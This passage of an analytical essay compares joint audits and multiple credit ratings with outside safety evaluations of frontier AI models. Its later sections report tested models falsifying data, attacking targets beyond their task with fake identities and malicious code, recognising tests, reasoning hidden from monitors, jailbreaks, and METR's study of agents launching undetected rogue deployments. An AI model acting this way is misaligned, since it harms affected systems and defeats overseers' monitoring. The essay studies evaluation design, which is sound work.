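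Danish experience gives the market argument some support. In the sample studied by Lesage and colleagues, 95 percent of companies had switched to a single auditor by the end of 2010 and 85 percent had chosen a Big Four firm, so ending the joint audit requirement increased the Big Four's market share. South Africa's central bank, however, requires large banks to have joint auditors, yet the Big Four have a larger share of the market in banking than in sectors without the requirement. Large clients that must hire two firms can hire both from the Big Four.

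The Danish repeal also counted against the European Commission's proposal to make joint audits mandatory, and the Commission dropped the idea after a consultation. The draft law that accompanied its *Impact Assessment* (2011) offered companies an incentive instead. According to Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues, companies with joint auditors could have kept them for longer, but the plan met resistance in a committee of the European Parliament. The final 2014 law left joint audits voluntary and let each member state decide whether to allow longer terms.

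Forvis Mazars' *What is joint audit* (2022) lists seven member states, including Denmark and Sweden, that allow longer auditor terms for companies that choose joint audit. Danish companies had not returned to joint audit by 2019 despite this offer. Besides France, the document lists only Bulgaria and Croatia as requiring joint audits. Bulgaria requires them for banks, insurers and pension funds, and Croatia for its largest public interest entities.

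### Britain: from joint audits to shared ones

British concern about audit quality grew after the failure of Carillion, a large construction and services company. Four months after KPMG approved its 2016 accounts, Carillion announced that it was cutting the value of its contracts by as much as its total profits over the previous seven years. In 2019 the Competition and Markets Authority recommended compulsory joint audits for most large listed companies, with at least one auditor from outside the Big Four.

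The authority wanted more firms able to audit large companies, so that clients would have a choice and the market could survive the loss of one of the Big Four. Dijkgraaf and colleagues report that it did not expect better audits in the short term. It thought the smaller firms would need at least five years to build capacity, and that quality would then improve through competition. It also accepted that fees could rise. Academic experts told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that no research had shown a link between competition and audit quality.

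The audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), opposed the plan in the same year. It saw no clear evidence that the French system had improved audits, and pointed out that Denmark, Sweden and Canada had moved away from compulsory joint audits. It also doubted that the plan would have much effect on the market, since the Big Four still earned 85 percent of the fees from France's largest listed clients. In a government-commissioned review, also in 2019, Donald Brydon declined to consider joint audits as a way to improve audit quality because the data were missing.

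In 2021 the UK government proposed "managed shared audits" instead of joint audits. The audit committees of the 350 largest listed companies would invite bids for the group audit, which a Big Four firm could still win, and invite a smaller firm to bid for the audit of one or more subsidiaries. The government preferred this mainly because it limits the smaller firm's liability. The smaller firm in a joint audit signs the opinion on the whole group and is responsible for it, whereas in a shared audit it is liable only for the part it audits. It can therefore grow without risking ruin because of a mistake in a part of the group it did not audit. Dijkgraaf and colleagues also expect fees to rise less than under joint audits, since the firms would duplicate less work.

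The change removed most of the protection against capture that a second auditor might have offered. The smaller firm that audits a subsidiary doesn't sign the group accounts and cannot block them. If the group's managers persuade the group auditor to accept an inflated value for a business they bought, the smaller firm may audit a warehouse company elsewhere in the group well and never see the valuation. The group auditor reviews the smaller firm's work, so the subsidiary may be checked twice, but no second auditor checks the group auditor's own judgements.

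A senior finance manager at Randstad, a Dutch staffing company in the Dutch study that uses shared audits, disagreed that joint auditors would do better. He argued that fraud comes from tampering inside the business, which two audit firms do not uncover by talking to each other. He preferred small local firms that audit subsidiaries' own accounts. His argument is plausible for false invoices at a subsidiary but less convincing for accounts that the group's own managers distort.

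The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, had suggested a version closer to a second check, in which an independent audit firm with no part in the audit would review all of it before the auditor signed. The two firms would not share the work, so they could not divide it unequally. The reviewer would still depend on the evidence the first firm had collected.

By the start of 2026, Britain had not made either joint or shared audits compulsory. Biswas and colleagues set out to estimate the effect of the proposed British rule, but their favourable findings from France came too late for the 2019 debate.

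### What this means for a mandate

The Danish repeal is strong evidence that almost all companies will hire one auditor if given the choice, so a country that wants two at every listed company will have to require them. This preference is not an argument against a mandate designed to prevent capture, since few managers would volunteer for any check on themselves. The Danish requirement also shows that compulsion achieves little if the law demands two signatures but lets the firms decide how to divide the work. Both auditors gain when one does nearly all the work and the other collects a modest fee for signing, and the client saves money too. Only someone outside that arrangement has a reason to object, so the French thresholds and inspections matter more than the bare requirement to appoint two firms.

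The Swedish results are encouraging, but they come from companies that chose joint audits, and a mandate would mostly affect companies that do not want them. A second auditor might find more at those companies, because there is more to find, or their managers might look for the least demanding firm that satisfies the law. The Swedish data cannot show which effect would be larger. A mandate would also remove any value joint audits have as a signal, because every company would have one.

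The decisions in Brussels and London provide the least evidence about capture, because both proposals aimed chiefly to change the audit market and their opponents responded on those terms. The FRC was right that there was no good evidence that joint audits improve audit quality, but that does not show that they fail. The Dutch investors' association VEB suggested a pilot. To be useful for studying capture, a pilot would have to assign second auditors to companies at random, so that the result could not be explained by more careful companies volunteering or by differences between countries. It could also have the regulator choose the second firm for some companies and let other companies choose their own, which would show whether the number of auditors matters more than who picks them.

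## Credit ratings: two separate verdicts paid for by the same issuer

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The issuer, which is the company or bank that sells the debt to investors, usually picks the agencies and pays each for a separate rating. Credit ratings resemble outside evaluations of AI models more than joint audits do, because the client chooses the evaluators and each reaches its own verdict, whereas joint auditors sign one shared report. Researchers can also check ratings more easily than audits, by seeing which debts later went unpaid.

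### How an issuer buys a rating

Investors used to pay for ratings, but the agencies began charging issuers in the early 1970s. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, mention the photocopier as the likely reason, presumably because it let investors copy ratings without paying.

For complicated products, the issuer typically proposes a structure and asks an agency for a "shadow rating", a private indication of the rating it would give. The rating becomes official only if the issuer pays to publish it. *Rating Shopping or Catering* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) describes what happens before then. The bank arranging the deal stays in close contact with the agency's analysts and may argue for a higher rating. The agencies do not discuss their assumptions with each other, but the bank can tell one agency what the other has indicated. Before the Dodd-Frank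 Act reformed American financial regulation in 2010, a bank that disliked a rating could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating secret.

Agencies had good reason to fear losing business this way. Eric Kolchinsky, a former managing director at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he was able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal while running his unit. The banker hired another agency and still got the two top ratings he wanted.

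The comparison with AI evaluation has limits. Credit ratings use a common scale, while AI evaluators often answer different questions, and some depend on the client for access rather than fees.

### Shopping and catering

Suppose an issuer wants the top rating, AAA, for 80 percent of a deal. One agency thinks 80 percent is safe, while another thinks only 70 percent is. If the issuer drops the stricter agency and publishes the other's rating, that is called shopping. If the stricter agency instead raises its figure to 80 percent to stay on the deal, that is called catering.

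Shopping can mislead investors even when every agency is honest, because the issuer selects which ratings investors see. Catering is a form of capture, since the agency changes its judgement to keep the issuer's business. An agency has less reason to cater if the issuer cannot shop for another rating.

The difference affects how informative a second rating is. If issuers shop but agencies keep to their standards, a deal with two AAA ratings has passed two honest checks and should be safer than a deal with one. If agencies cater, the second AAA rating may only show that the second agency wanted the fee. Making issuers reveal every agency they consulted would expose shopping but not catering, because agencies that cater would all have given favourable ratings.

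### Why an issuer hides the lower rating

Skreta and Veldkamp model ratings shopping with two agencies that give honest, unbiased estimates of an asset's value. The issuer can obtain one or both ratings and choose which to publish. Publishing both reduces investors' uncertainty, so they will pay more, but publishing only the higher one makes the asset look better. The more profitable choice depends on how far apart the ratings are.

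In a simplified version of the model, investors initially value an asset at 10 and consider this estimate as uncertain as a single rating. They average it with the published ratings, then subtract 1/n as compensation for the remaining risk, where n is the number of estimates averaged, including their own.

| Ratings the issuer obtained | Price if it publishes both | Price if it publishes only the higher |
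|---|---|---|
| 10.5 and 10.0 | 9.83 | 9.75 |
| 11.5 and 9.0 | 9.83 | 10.25 |

Both pairs have the same average, so full publication gives the same price. The issuer does better by publishing both ratings when they are close together and by hiding the lower one when they are far apart.

Skreta and Veldkamp call an asset more complex if its ratings contain more noise. They argue that ratings were inflated before the 2008 crisis because issuers were selling more complex products, which made ratings differ more and shopping more profitable. Shopping can therefore start to distort ratings without any agency becoming less honest. A test of a new AI capability may also be noisy, which would make choosing between evaluators more valuable to the developer.

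Adding agencies increases the bias. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the higher of two ratings exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, the highest of three by 0.85, and the highest of four by 1.03.

Skreta and Veldkamp's model is built on the assumption that investors take published ratings at face value. They defend this by arguing that investors had learned from simpler assets and needed time to notice the change. If investors fully understood the issuer's incentives, they would treat a missing rating as bad news, and issuers would have to publish every rating.

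Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, show that issuers can still hide ratings when investors are fully rational, as long as investors do not know which ratings the issuer obtained. Investors allow for the bias in the price they pay, but they still learn less about the asset from the published ratings, which leads to poor investments. When the market knows that a rating exists, the issuer has to disclose it. A public record of every agency the issuer approached would therefore help even without a law requiring the ratings to be published.

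### Two different models, the same top rating

Griffin and colleagues tested whether shopping or catering better explains the pre-crisis ratings of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools many loans or bonds and divides the income into slices called tranches. The senior tranche is paid first, so the junior tranches absorb losses before it does. If the AAA tranche makes up 80 percent of the deal, the pool can lose about 20 percent before the AAA investors lose anything. An agency can therefore be lenient by allowing a larger AAA tranche.

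Their main sample covers 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, with AAA tranches worth $1.8 trillion. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two largest agencies, both rated 84.7 percent of these tranches by value. This fits poorly with simple ratings shopping, in which issuers drop the stricter agency. When both agencies rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, the other also did in 96.3 percent of cases by value.

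The agencies gave the same ratings despite making different assumptions about risk. Griffin and colleagues compared these assumptions for 716 CDOs that both agencies had rated. The estimated default probabilities differed by an average of 30 percent, and the estimated default correlations by 57 percent. When Griffin and colleagues ran both sets of assumptions through their copy of S&P's model, the allowable size of the AAA tranche differed by an average of 6 percentage points of the deal, which is more than many entire junior tranches. Moody's assumptions were more lenient in 63 percent of deals.

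The agencies reached matching ratings by approving larger AAA tranches than their own models supported. For example, an agency whose model supported a AAA tranche of 70 percent might approve one of 77 percent. Griffin and colleagues call the extra 7 points an adjustment. They compared the size of these adjustments with the gap between the two agencies' models, after accounting for the deal's risk and type. For every 10 points by which Moody's model allowed a larger AAA tranche, S&P's adjustment was about 7 points larger. When S&P's model allowed the larger tranche, Moody's adjustment rose by about 3.5 points for every 10.

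An adjustment can be legitimate, because an analyst may know that a CDO has an unusually good manager or extra protection that the model omits. But such knowledge should not normally move an agency's figure closer to its competitor's. If it does, the two ratings are not independent, whatever the motive.

S&P's adjustments also moved towards Moody's figure when Moody's model was stricter. This fits the catering explanation less well, because S&P was then under no pressure to be more lenient. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks usually designed their deals around Moody's model. If they did, S&P would appear to follow Moody's in both directions, even if it gave way only when Moody's was more lenient. The final AAA tranches were on average 6.5 points away from what Moody's model implied and 8.4 points away from what S&P's implied.

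Later downgrades are a better test of motive. If the adjustments had reflected real knowledge about a deal, they should not have predicted downgrades, but they did. A one-standard-deviation increase in S&P's adjustment raised the odds of a later S&P downgrade by 93 percent in the basic estimate. For Moody's, the increase was 32 to 42 percent. S&P also tended to downgrade a CDO further than Moody's did if it had originally considered the assets riskier than Moody's had. After the deals were sold and the market had collapsed, each agency moved back towards its original assessment.

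Investors had no warning of this, and neither the adjustments nor the disagreements over risk affected the yields they demanded when they bought the CDOs. Griffin and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out every other explanation, but the downgrades make catering the most convincing one. An investor who saw two AAA ratings would have thought the agencies agreed, although they had started from very different views of the risk.

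### How deals with two ratings performed

Where price data were available, investors accepted a yield about 4 basis points (0.04 percentage points) lower on AAA tranches with ratings from both Moody's and S&P than on deals with only one of the two. On an average AAA tranche of $547 million lasting seven years, this was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer, while a rating for a deal of that size cost around $500,000. Buying a second AAA rating was therefore profitable even if it gave investors no new information.

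The deals with both ratings then did worse. Griffin and colleagues measured this partly by events of default, which don't depend on the agencies' own later ratings. The contract defines these events in advance, and they range from failing an interest coverage test to missing an interest payment.

| Outcome | Deals with only one of the two agencies, compared with deals with both |
|---|---|
| Event of default, after accounting for yield, year and type of assets | 0.37 times the odds |
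| Downgrades by S&P, where only S&P rated the deal | About half the odds |
| Downgrades by Moody's, where only Moody's rated the deal | No clear difference after accounting for yield |

If a CDO with both ratings had a 30 percent chance of an event of default, a comparable CDO with one rating would have about a 14 percent chance, because its odds would be 0.37 times as high.

The second rating may not have caused the losses. Only 11 percent of the deals were rated by just one of the two agencies, and their issuers may have differed in ways the data do not show. Griffin and colleagues suggest that issuers may have sought both ratings for their weaker deals, or sold those deals to less sophisticated investors. Among CDOs issued up to 2005, deals with two ratings had events of default about as often as the others, or slightly less often. The large gap appeared among deals from 2006 and 2007,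 just before the market collapsed.

Other research has found better results for double ratings. Griffin and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Benmelech and Dlugosz, which found more downgrades among asset-backed securities with a single rating, as one would expect if issuers shop for favorable ratings. That study examined the securities inside CDOs rather than the CDOs themselves, and its data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Owlett (2016), a student thesis, repeated the comparison with CDOs issued after the crisis and found fewer downgrades among those with two ratings. It also found that S&P and Moody's disagreed less often about AAA ratings, which Owlett attributes to issuers informally sounding out agencies before requesting a rating. A thesis is weaker evidence than the original study, but the result suggests that the poor record of double ratings may be limited to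 the boom years.

The pre-crisis evidence still shows that two separate verdicts are not automatically safer than one. In the earlier numerical example, two evaluators let a flaw through less often because either could block it. A strict agency could not block a CDO if the bank could hire another agency in its place, so it had little to gain from objecting.

### What a third rating adds

Ordinary corporate bonds are simpler than CDOs, and most have ratings from both Moody's and S&P. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2012), in *Tiebreaker*, asked why many issuers also buy a rating from Fitch, the third-largest agency. In their sample from 2002 to 2007, between 40 and 60 percent of bonds had a Fitch rating.

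Financial regulation is one reason. Some investors are restricted from holding bonds rated below "investment grade", the safer part of the rating scale. *Dion Bongaerts publishes in the Journal of Finance*, a summary by Bongaerts's research institute, ERIM, explains that regulators use the worse rating when a bond has two and the median when it has three.

Suppose Moody's rates a bond just above the investment-grade boundary and S&P rates it just below. With two ratings, the lower one counts, so the bond is not investment grade. If the issuer adds a rating from Fitch, the median counts. The bond becomes investment grade if Fitch agrees with Moody's, and its classification stays the same if Fitch agrees with S&P. The median of three ratings can never be lower than the worse of the first two, so the issuer risks only Fitch's fee.

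Bongaerts and colleagues considered whether a third rating gives investors new information, results from issuers shopping for a better rating, or helps a bond meet regulatory requirements. Their comparisons of the ratings, how well they predicted default, and how bond yields changed supported only the regulatory explanation. The extra ratings did not seem to add significant information about credit quality.

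This makes multiple ratings look less suspect than the CDO evidence does, since issuers of ordinary bonds may buy another opinion because the rules reward it. But it is also evidence that another evaluator doesn't always add knowledge. Griffin and colleagues interpret the same study as some evidence of shopping near the investment-grade boundary. The two interpretations overlap, because an issuer has most reason to seek a favourable third opinion when it could change the bond's regulatory class.

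The median rule also weakens the protection that two evaluators can provide. In the earlier example, each evaluator had an independent 0.2 chance of being captured. If either of two can block, a flaw gets through with probability 0.04. If the client may call in a third whenever the first two disagree, and the majority decides, the probability is

0.04 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.104,

where 0.32 is the chance that the client has captured exactly one of the first two. Adding a tiebreaker reduces false alarms, but it also makes a flaw more than twice as likely to get through.

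Who pays for an additional rating may matter more than how many ratings there are. Griffin and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that competition from Fitch, which issuers pay, lowered the quality of Moody's and S&P's corporate ratings. They also cite Xia, who found that competition from Egan-Jones, which investors pay, improved the quality of S&P's ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp agree that ratings bought by investors would suffer less from shopping. But they warn that investors could free-ride on ratings others had bought, and that the market for ratings might then collapse.

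### Europe's two-rating rule

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) made a second rating compulsory for structured finance instruments, the category that includes CDOs. Under Article 8c, an issuer that wants a rating for such an instrument must appoint at least two agencies to rate it "independently of each other". The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises rating agencies in the EU, publishes the text of the article with its conditions for independence. The agencies may not:

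- belong to the same group
- be shareholders or members of one another
- hold voting rights in one another
- have the power to appoint or remove one another's board members
- share board members
- control or dominate one another.

These conditions all concern ties between the agencies, not their ties to the issuer, which still chooses and pays both. Moody's and S&P were separate competitors when they rated the CDOs that Griffin and colleagues studied, so such conditions would probably not have prevented the adjustments.

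According to ESMA's *Competition, choice and conflicts of interest in the credit rating industry* (2015), the rule was meant to restore investors' confidence in structured finance and make them less dependent on a single rating. Most of the issuers, investors and agencies that answered ESMA's questions about the rule said it had had little or no effect, because issuers already bought more than one rating. The European Central Bank also required two ratings before it would accept structured finance instruments as collateral for loans to banks. Only one issuer reported buying an extra rating because of the rule, at a cost of about €70,000.

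Some investors found multiple ratings useful, but none who responded wanted the law to require them. Some feared that a mandate would encourage people to rely on ratings too much. Only six agencies were rating structured finance instruments in the EU, which also limited the choice. ESMA's stakeholder group considered it too early to judge the requirement.

A year later, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2016) was more positive. More agencies, including small ones, had begun to rate structured finance instruments, and it concluded that the rule seemed beneficial. It also identified a serious gap, which was that the law did not require the issuer to publish the second rating, though the rating can affect the market only if investors know about it. The Commission expected investors to ask for the missing rating and to regard an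 instrument without one as lower quality. The same reasoning forces disclosure in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, and it works better under a mandate because investors know that the issuer must have hired a second agency.

The mandate therefore makes simple shopping harder but does little to prevent catering. Griffin and colleagues proposed that agencies publish their main assumptions, their fees and any adjustments beyond their models, so that outsiders could see when an agency had moved its rating towards a more lenient competitor's. They also warned that European efforts to increase competition between agencies could lower the quality of ratings unless further safeguards were added.

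The 2013 regulation is still in force, although a 2017 law on securitisation changed the term for the instruments it covers. ESMA based its assessment of the two-rating rule on what market participants said, and the Commission relied on the number of agencies, so neither review shows whether ratings became more accurate. Comparing later defaults would be difficult because most of these instruments already had two ratings before the rule, and the law now leaves almost none with a single rating. France's joint audit requirement creates the same problem by leaving few companies with a single auditor to compare.

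## Before a model's release: how many outsiders test it, and whether they test the same thing

Two agencies that rate the same bond answer the same question on a similar scale, so investors can at least see whether the agencies agree. Outside evaluations of frontier AI models rarely allow this comparison. A developer may name many evaluators in a model's system card, but most of them will have studied something no other outsider looked at.

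Outside checks mattered more for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, than for earlier models. OpenAI classes it as its first model with Critical cybersecurity capability, which roughly means that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by five named outside evaluators and four unnamed companies.

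### Who tested GPT-6 Astra

| Evaluator | What it tested | Access | Time | Published account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, which tests AI systems' resistance to attack | Whether instructions hidden in outside content can hijack the model | A version with safeguards | Not stated | System card |
| AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government | Whether the model oversteps its instructions or sabotages research, and whether it could hide its reasoning from monitors | Included the model's raw written reasoning | "Limited" for the tests of hidden reasoning | System card, and its own post on one test |
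| Apollo Research | Strategic deception and sabotage | A near-final version, with visible reasoning for two days | Three days | System card |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and skills, and whether safeguards refuse harmful requests | Pre-release versions, including one without the usual refusals | Not stated | System card |
| Irregular, a security company | Ability to attack computer systems | Not stated | Not stated | System card and its own article |
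| Four unnamed companies | Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards | A test interface that showed which safeguards had blocked a request | Not stated | System card |

The total is nine at most, because OpenAI does not say whether the four unnamed companies are separate from the named ones. The evaluators covered seven topics: hijacking, misbehaviour, hidden reasoning, biological ability, refusal of biological requests, cyber ability and jailbreaks. Only two of these topics had more than one outside evaluator. AISI and Apollo both studied misbehaviour, and the four unnamed companies all looked for jailbreaks. No outsider tested whether Astra could speed up AI research. OpenAI relied on its own tests to decide that Astra fell below its High threshold for that ability.

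The jailbreak testing comes closest to having several outsiders test the same thing. None of the four companies found a jailbreak that met the criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI set those criteria, and for cybersecurity it used the same benchmark, ExploitBench, to judge whether a jailbroken model was still dangerous. If that benchmark misses a kind of harm, all four companies' results will miss it too. OpenAI also reports a single combined result, so readers cannot tell whether all four searched hard or one did most of the searching.

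OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and OpenAI then took measures against them. The outside companies may have started testing after those measures were in place. They also had less information than OpenAI's team, which could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules. OpenAI regards its long relationships with these companies as an advantage because they learn its policies and refine their methods from one launch to the next. The French audit regulator sees such familiarity as a risk when one auditor stays with a client for many years.

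### Two outsiders on misbehaviour

Apollo put Astra into six test environments. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100 runs. When the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs.

AISI built a different scenario, in which Astra had to solve a hard cybersecurity challenge after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra could reach, so it could not harm real systems. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge. It sometimes created fake identities or made useful contributions to an open-source project to win the developers' trust before submitting malicious code. When the instructions ruled out the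 internet more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

These results give very different impressions of the same model, but they are compatible because the two evaluators measured different behaviour. AISI also tested for sabotage of AI safety research, which is closer to Apollo's topic, and found none. That is also compatible with Apollo's finding, because if Astra misbehaves in 0.17 percent of runs, an evaluator who does 500 runs has a 43 percent chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

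AISI's testing was valuable because it found a failure that Apollo had not looked for, but it did not check Apollo's work. If Apollo had scored its runs wrongly, AISI's supply-chain results would not have revealed the mistake.

AISI's scenario is a better check on OpenAI. In one of its own tests, OpenAI chose the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and gave the models an easier way to get a solution, which was to attack a system outside the assignment. Sol attacked that system in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest effort setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary, and AISI's result confirms that it does not always.

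The two organisations also rank the models differently. OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, AISI reported in its own post that Astra carried out the simulated attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. AISI's part of the system card does not include this comparison. Someone who read only the card would learn that Astra sometimes oversteps its scope, but not that it did so more often than earlier models in AISI's test.

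Both outside evaluators had difficulty interpreting their results because Astra often suspected it was being tested. Apollo found that Astra mentioned this suspicion in 41.1 percent of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. For this reason, and because the testing period was short, Apollo considered Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence in either direction. In AISI's runs, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI could not say how far this influenced the attacks. The attacks would be less worrying if Astra made them only when it correctly recognised a simulation.

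A model that recognises tests can make honest, hard-working evaluators fail together. Suppose each evaluator has a 70 percent chance of exposing a dangerous tendency if the model behaves naturally. One evaluator then misses it 30 percent of the time, and two independent ones 9 percent. Now suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the model can recognise this whole kind of test and will behave well in all of them. One evaluator misses the tendency with probability

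0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58,

and two miss it with probability

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.454.

Adding evaluators cannot bring the figure below 0.4, but a different kind of evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in real use, could.

### Where outside results differ from OpenAI's own

On several other topics, the only comparison is between an outside evaluator and OpenAI. In biology, their figures for the model's ability are close. OpenAI gave Astra 322 virology questions from SecureBio, and it answered 55.8 percent correctly. It refused about 7 percent, so it scored about 60 percent on the questions it attempted. SecureBio, which leaves out refusals, reports 57.8 percent on its virology test. The agreement makes a simple measurement error less likely, but it cannot show whether the questions measure the right skills, because OpenAI's questions came from SecureBio.

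The figures for biological safeguards are further apart. In OpenAI's tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8 percent of the most severe requests and 97 percent of those with both harmful and legitimate uses. SecureBio found that a version with safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The two used different requests and may disagree about what is dangerous. SecureBio had also noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that when the model does not refuse, its answers can vary a great deal in risk. The gap shows that OpenAI's figures depend on what it counts as unsafe, but does not prove them wrong.

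Some differences come mostly from how the evaluators count. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of hidden-instruction attacks, whereas Gray Swan estimates an 8.5 percent chance that attackers succeed at least once in 15 attempts. If each attempt succeeded at OpenAI's rate of 0.21 percent and the attempts were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.9979¹⁵, or about 3 percent. Gray Swan's result is therefore nearly three times as high as OpenAI's on the same basis, although the raw percentages differ by a factor of about forty. The remaining difference may be because Gray Swan's curated attacks were harder.

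In cybersecurity, the outside evaluator, Irregular, found less danger than the developer, OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and did not break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Astra also took 29 hours to attack a browser version that lacked some protections, then another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access, which may explain part of the difference.

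OpenAI chose the more serious classification, so the weaker outside result did no harm here. But the Critical level depends on attacks against hardened targets, and Irregular saw none succeed. If OpenAI had wanted to place Astra in a lower category, Irregular's results would have partly supported that choice. An outside evaluator with less time or computing power than the developer may miss the abilities the developer would have reason to understate.

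Irregular gives context for its findings in its own article, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The system card mentions previously unknown flaws in browsers, for example, and the article explains that the test had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so a full attack would have needed another flaw. The article also concludes that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, a conclusion that OpenAI's summary leaves out. Irregular thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing, which reflects their working relationship but isn't evidence of bias.

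An outside check can also come from people the developer did not choose. Before release, AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve without writing out any reasoning, since monitors that read the reasoning would miss such work. It estimated that Astra could solve half of the problems that take people 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. After the release, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and possibly as low as 8 minutes or as high as an hour. Even this wide range supports AISI's conclusion that Astra's ability had risen sharply. These two evaluations are the closest any two outsiders came to answering the same question about Astra and publishing separate results.

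### Earlier models with more overlap

Outsiders covered some topics more thoroughly for earlier OpenAI models. In 2025 METR tested whether GPT-5 could automate AI research, copy itself and run beyond human control, or commit strategic sabotage. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* notes that METR was open about how a confidentiality agreement and a legal review limited its work. The system card for Astra, a far more capable model that came a year later, has no section on tests by METR and lists no outside evaluator for automated AI research.

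The same thing happened with cybersecurity. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI's card included separate sections on cyber ability from Irregular, AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body. For Astra, the first model at the Critical level, only Irregular has such a section. Government bodies may have tested Astra without publishing the results, but readers of its card cannot compare three outside assessments as they could for GPT-5.5.

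GPT-5.5 also shows why evaluators have to examine the same version of a model. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards against cyber misuse, and that outside companies it had engaged confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final version. AISI therefore neither confirmed nor disputed the fix in the version OpenAI released. A developer can still list two evaluators for the same safeguards when only one has checked the version people use. Transformer concludes that the public has to rely on OpenAI's word.

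Government bodies have worked together more closely in the past. The British and American institutes that later became AISI and CAISI published joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 that December. Each institute used its own tests in areas such as cybersecurity, so a mistake in one set could show up as a disagreement with the other. Neither depended on fees from the developers, but both needed the developers' cooperation to see the models early.

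In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. Anthropic examined several OpenAI models for behaviour such as helping with misuse and undermining oversight, while OpenAI tested two Claude models on topics including jailbreaks and false statements. In these tests, the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and made more mistakes. A developer that measured only false statements, or only refusals, would have missed this trade-off.

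A rival does not need the developer's business, so it has less reason than a contractor to be lenient. But it may gain from making a competitor look unsafe, or it may be lenient in the hope that the competitor will be lenient in return, much like the two auditors in Kofman and Lawarrée's model, who would both gain if both lied. The exchange also covered models that were already public, so it could not have stopped their release.

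Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* proposes that every developer run all the tests that any of them runs. This would make it harder for a developer to leave out a test on which its model does badly. It would not add a second evaluator, though, because each developer would still be testing its own model.

### One evaluator at four developers

METR has tried the reverse arrangement, in which one evaluator asks the same question at several developers. Its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

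METR considered whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information such as how staff used them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic working out how a malicious Claude could launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion, that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small one.

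This finding was unwelcome to all four companies, but METR published it. Working with four developers may have made publishing it easier. METR could have continued the project if one company had withdrawn, and a finding about the whole industry gives each company less reason to retaliate than a finding about that company alone.

The companies still had some control. Their participation depended on agreements that METR negotiated with help from the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company, and Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* indicates that the companies then had a say over the non-public evidence. METR partly addresses this by stating that, except where the report notes otherwise, no company's redactions removed anything important to the conclusions. Readers cannot verify this statement, but if it were false, METR would have made a specific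 false claim rather than merely left something out.

METR's work makes developers comparable, but it gives each of them only one check on whether agents could escape control. If METR's method misses a way for agents to escape, it will probably miss it at all four companies.

| | Average number of companies where evaluators miss the danger | Chance of missing it at one or more | Chance of missing it at all four |
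|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent evaluators, one per company | 0.4 | 34% | 0.01% |
| One evaluator with one method for all four | 0.4 | 10% | 10% |

The average number of misses is the same, but with one evaluator they all happen together. A financial regulator would face a similar problem if a flaw in one audit firm's methods affected every bank it audited. If a single miss could be disastrous, the shared evaluator looks better because it is less likely to miss anything at all. But four evaluators are much safer if protection depends on at least one company noticing the danger and warning the others.

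### A small field with shared tools and clients

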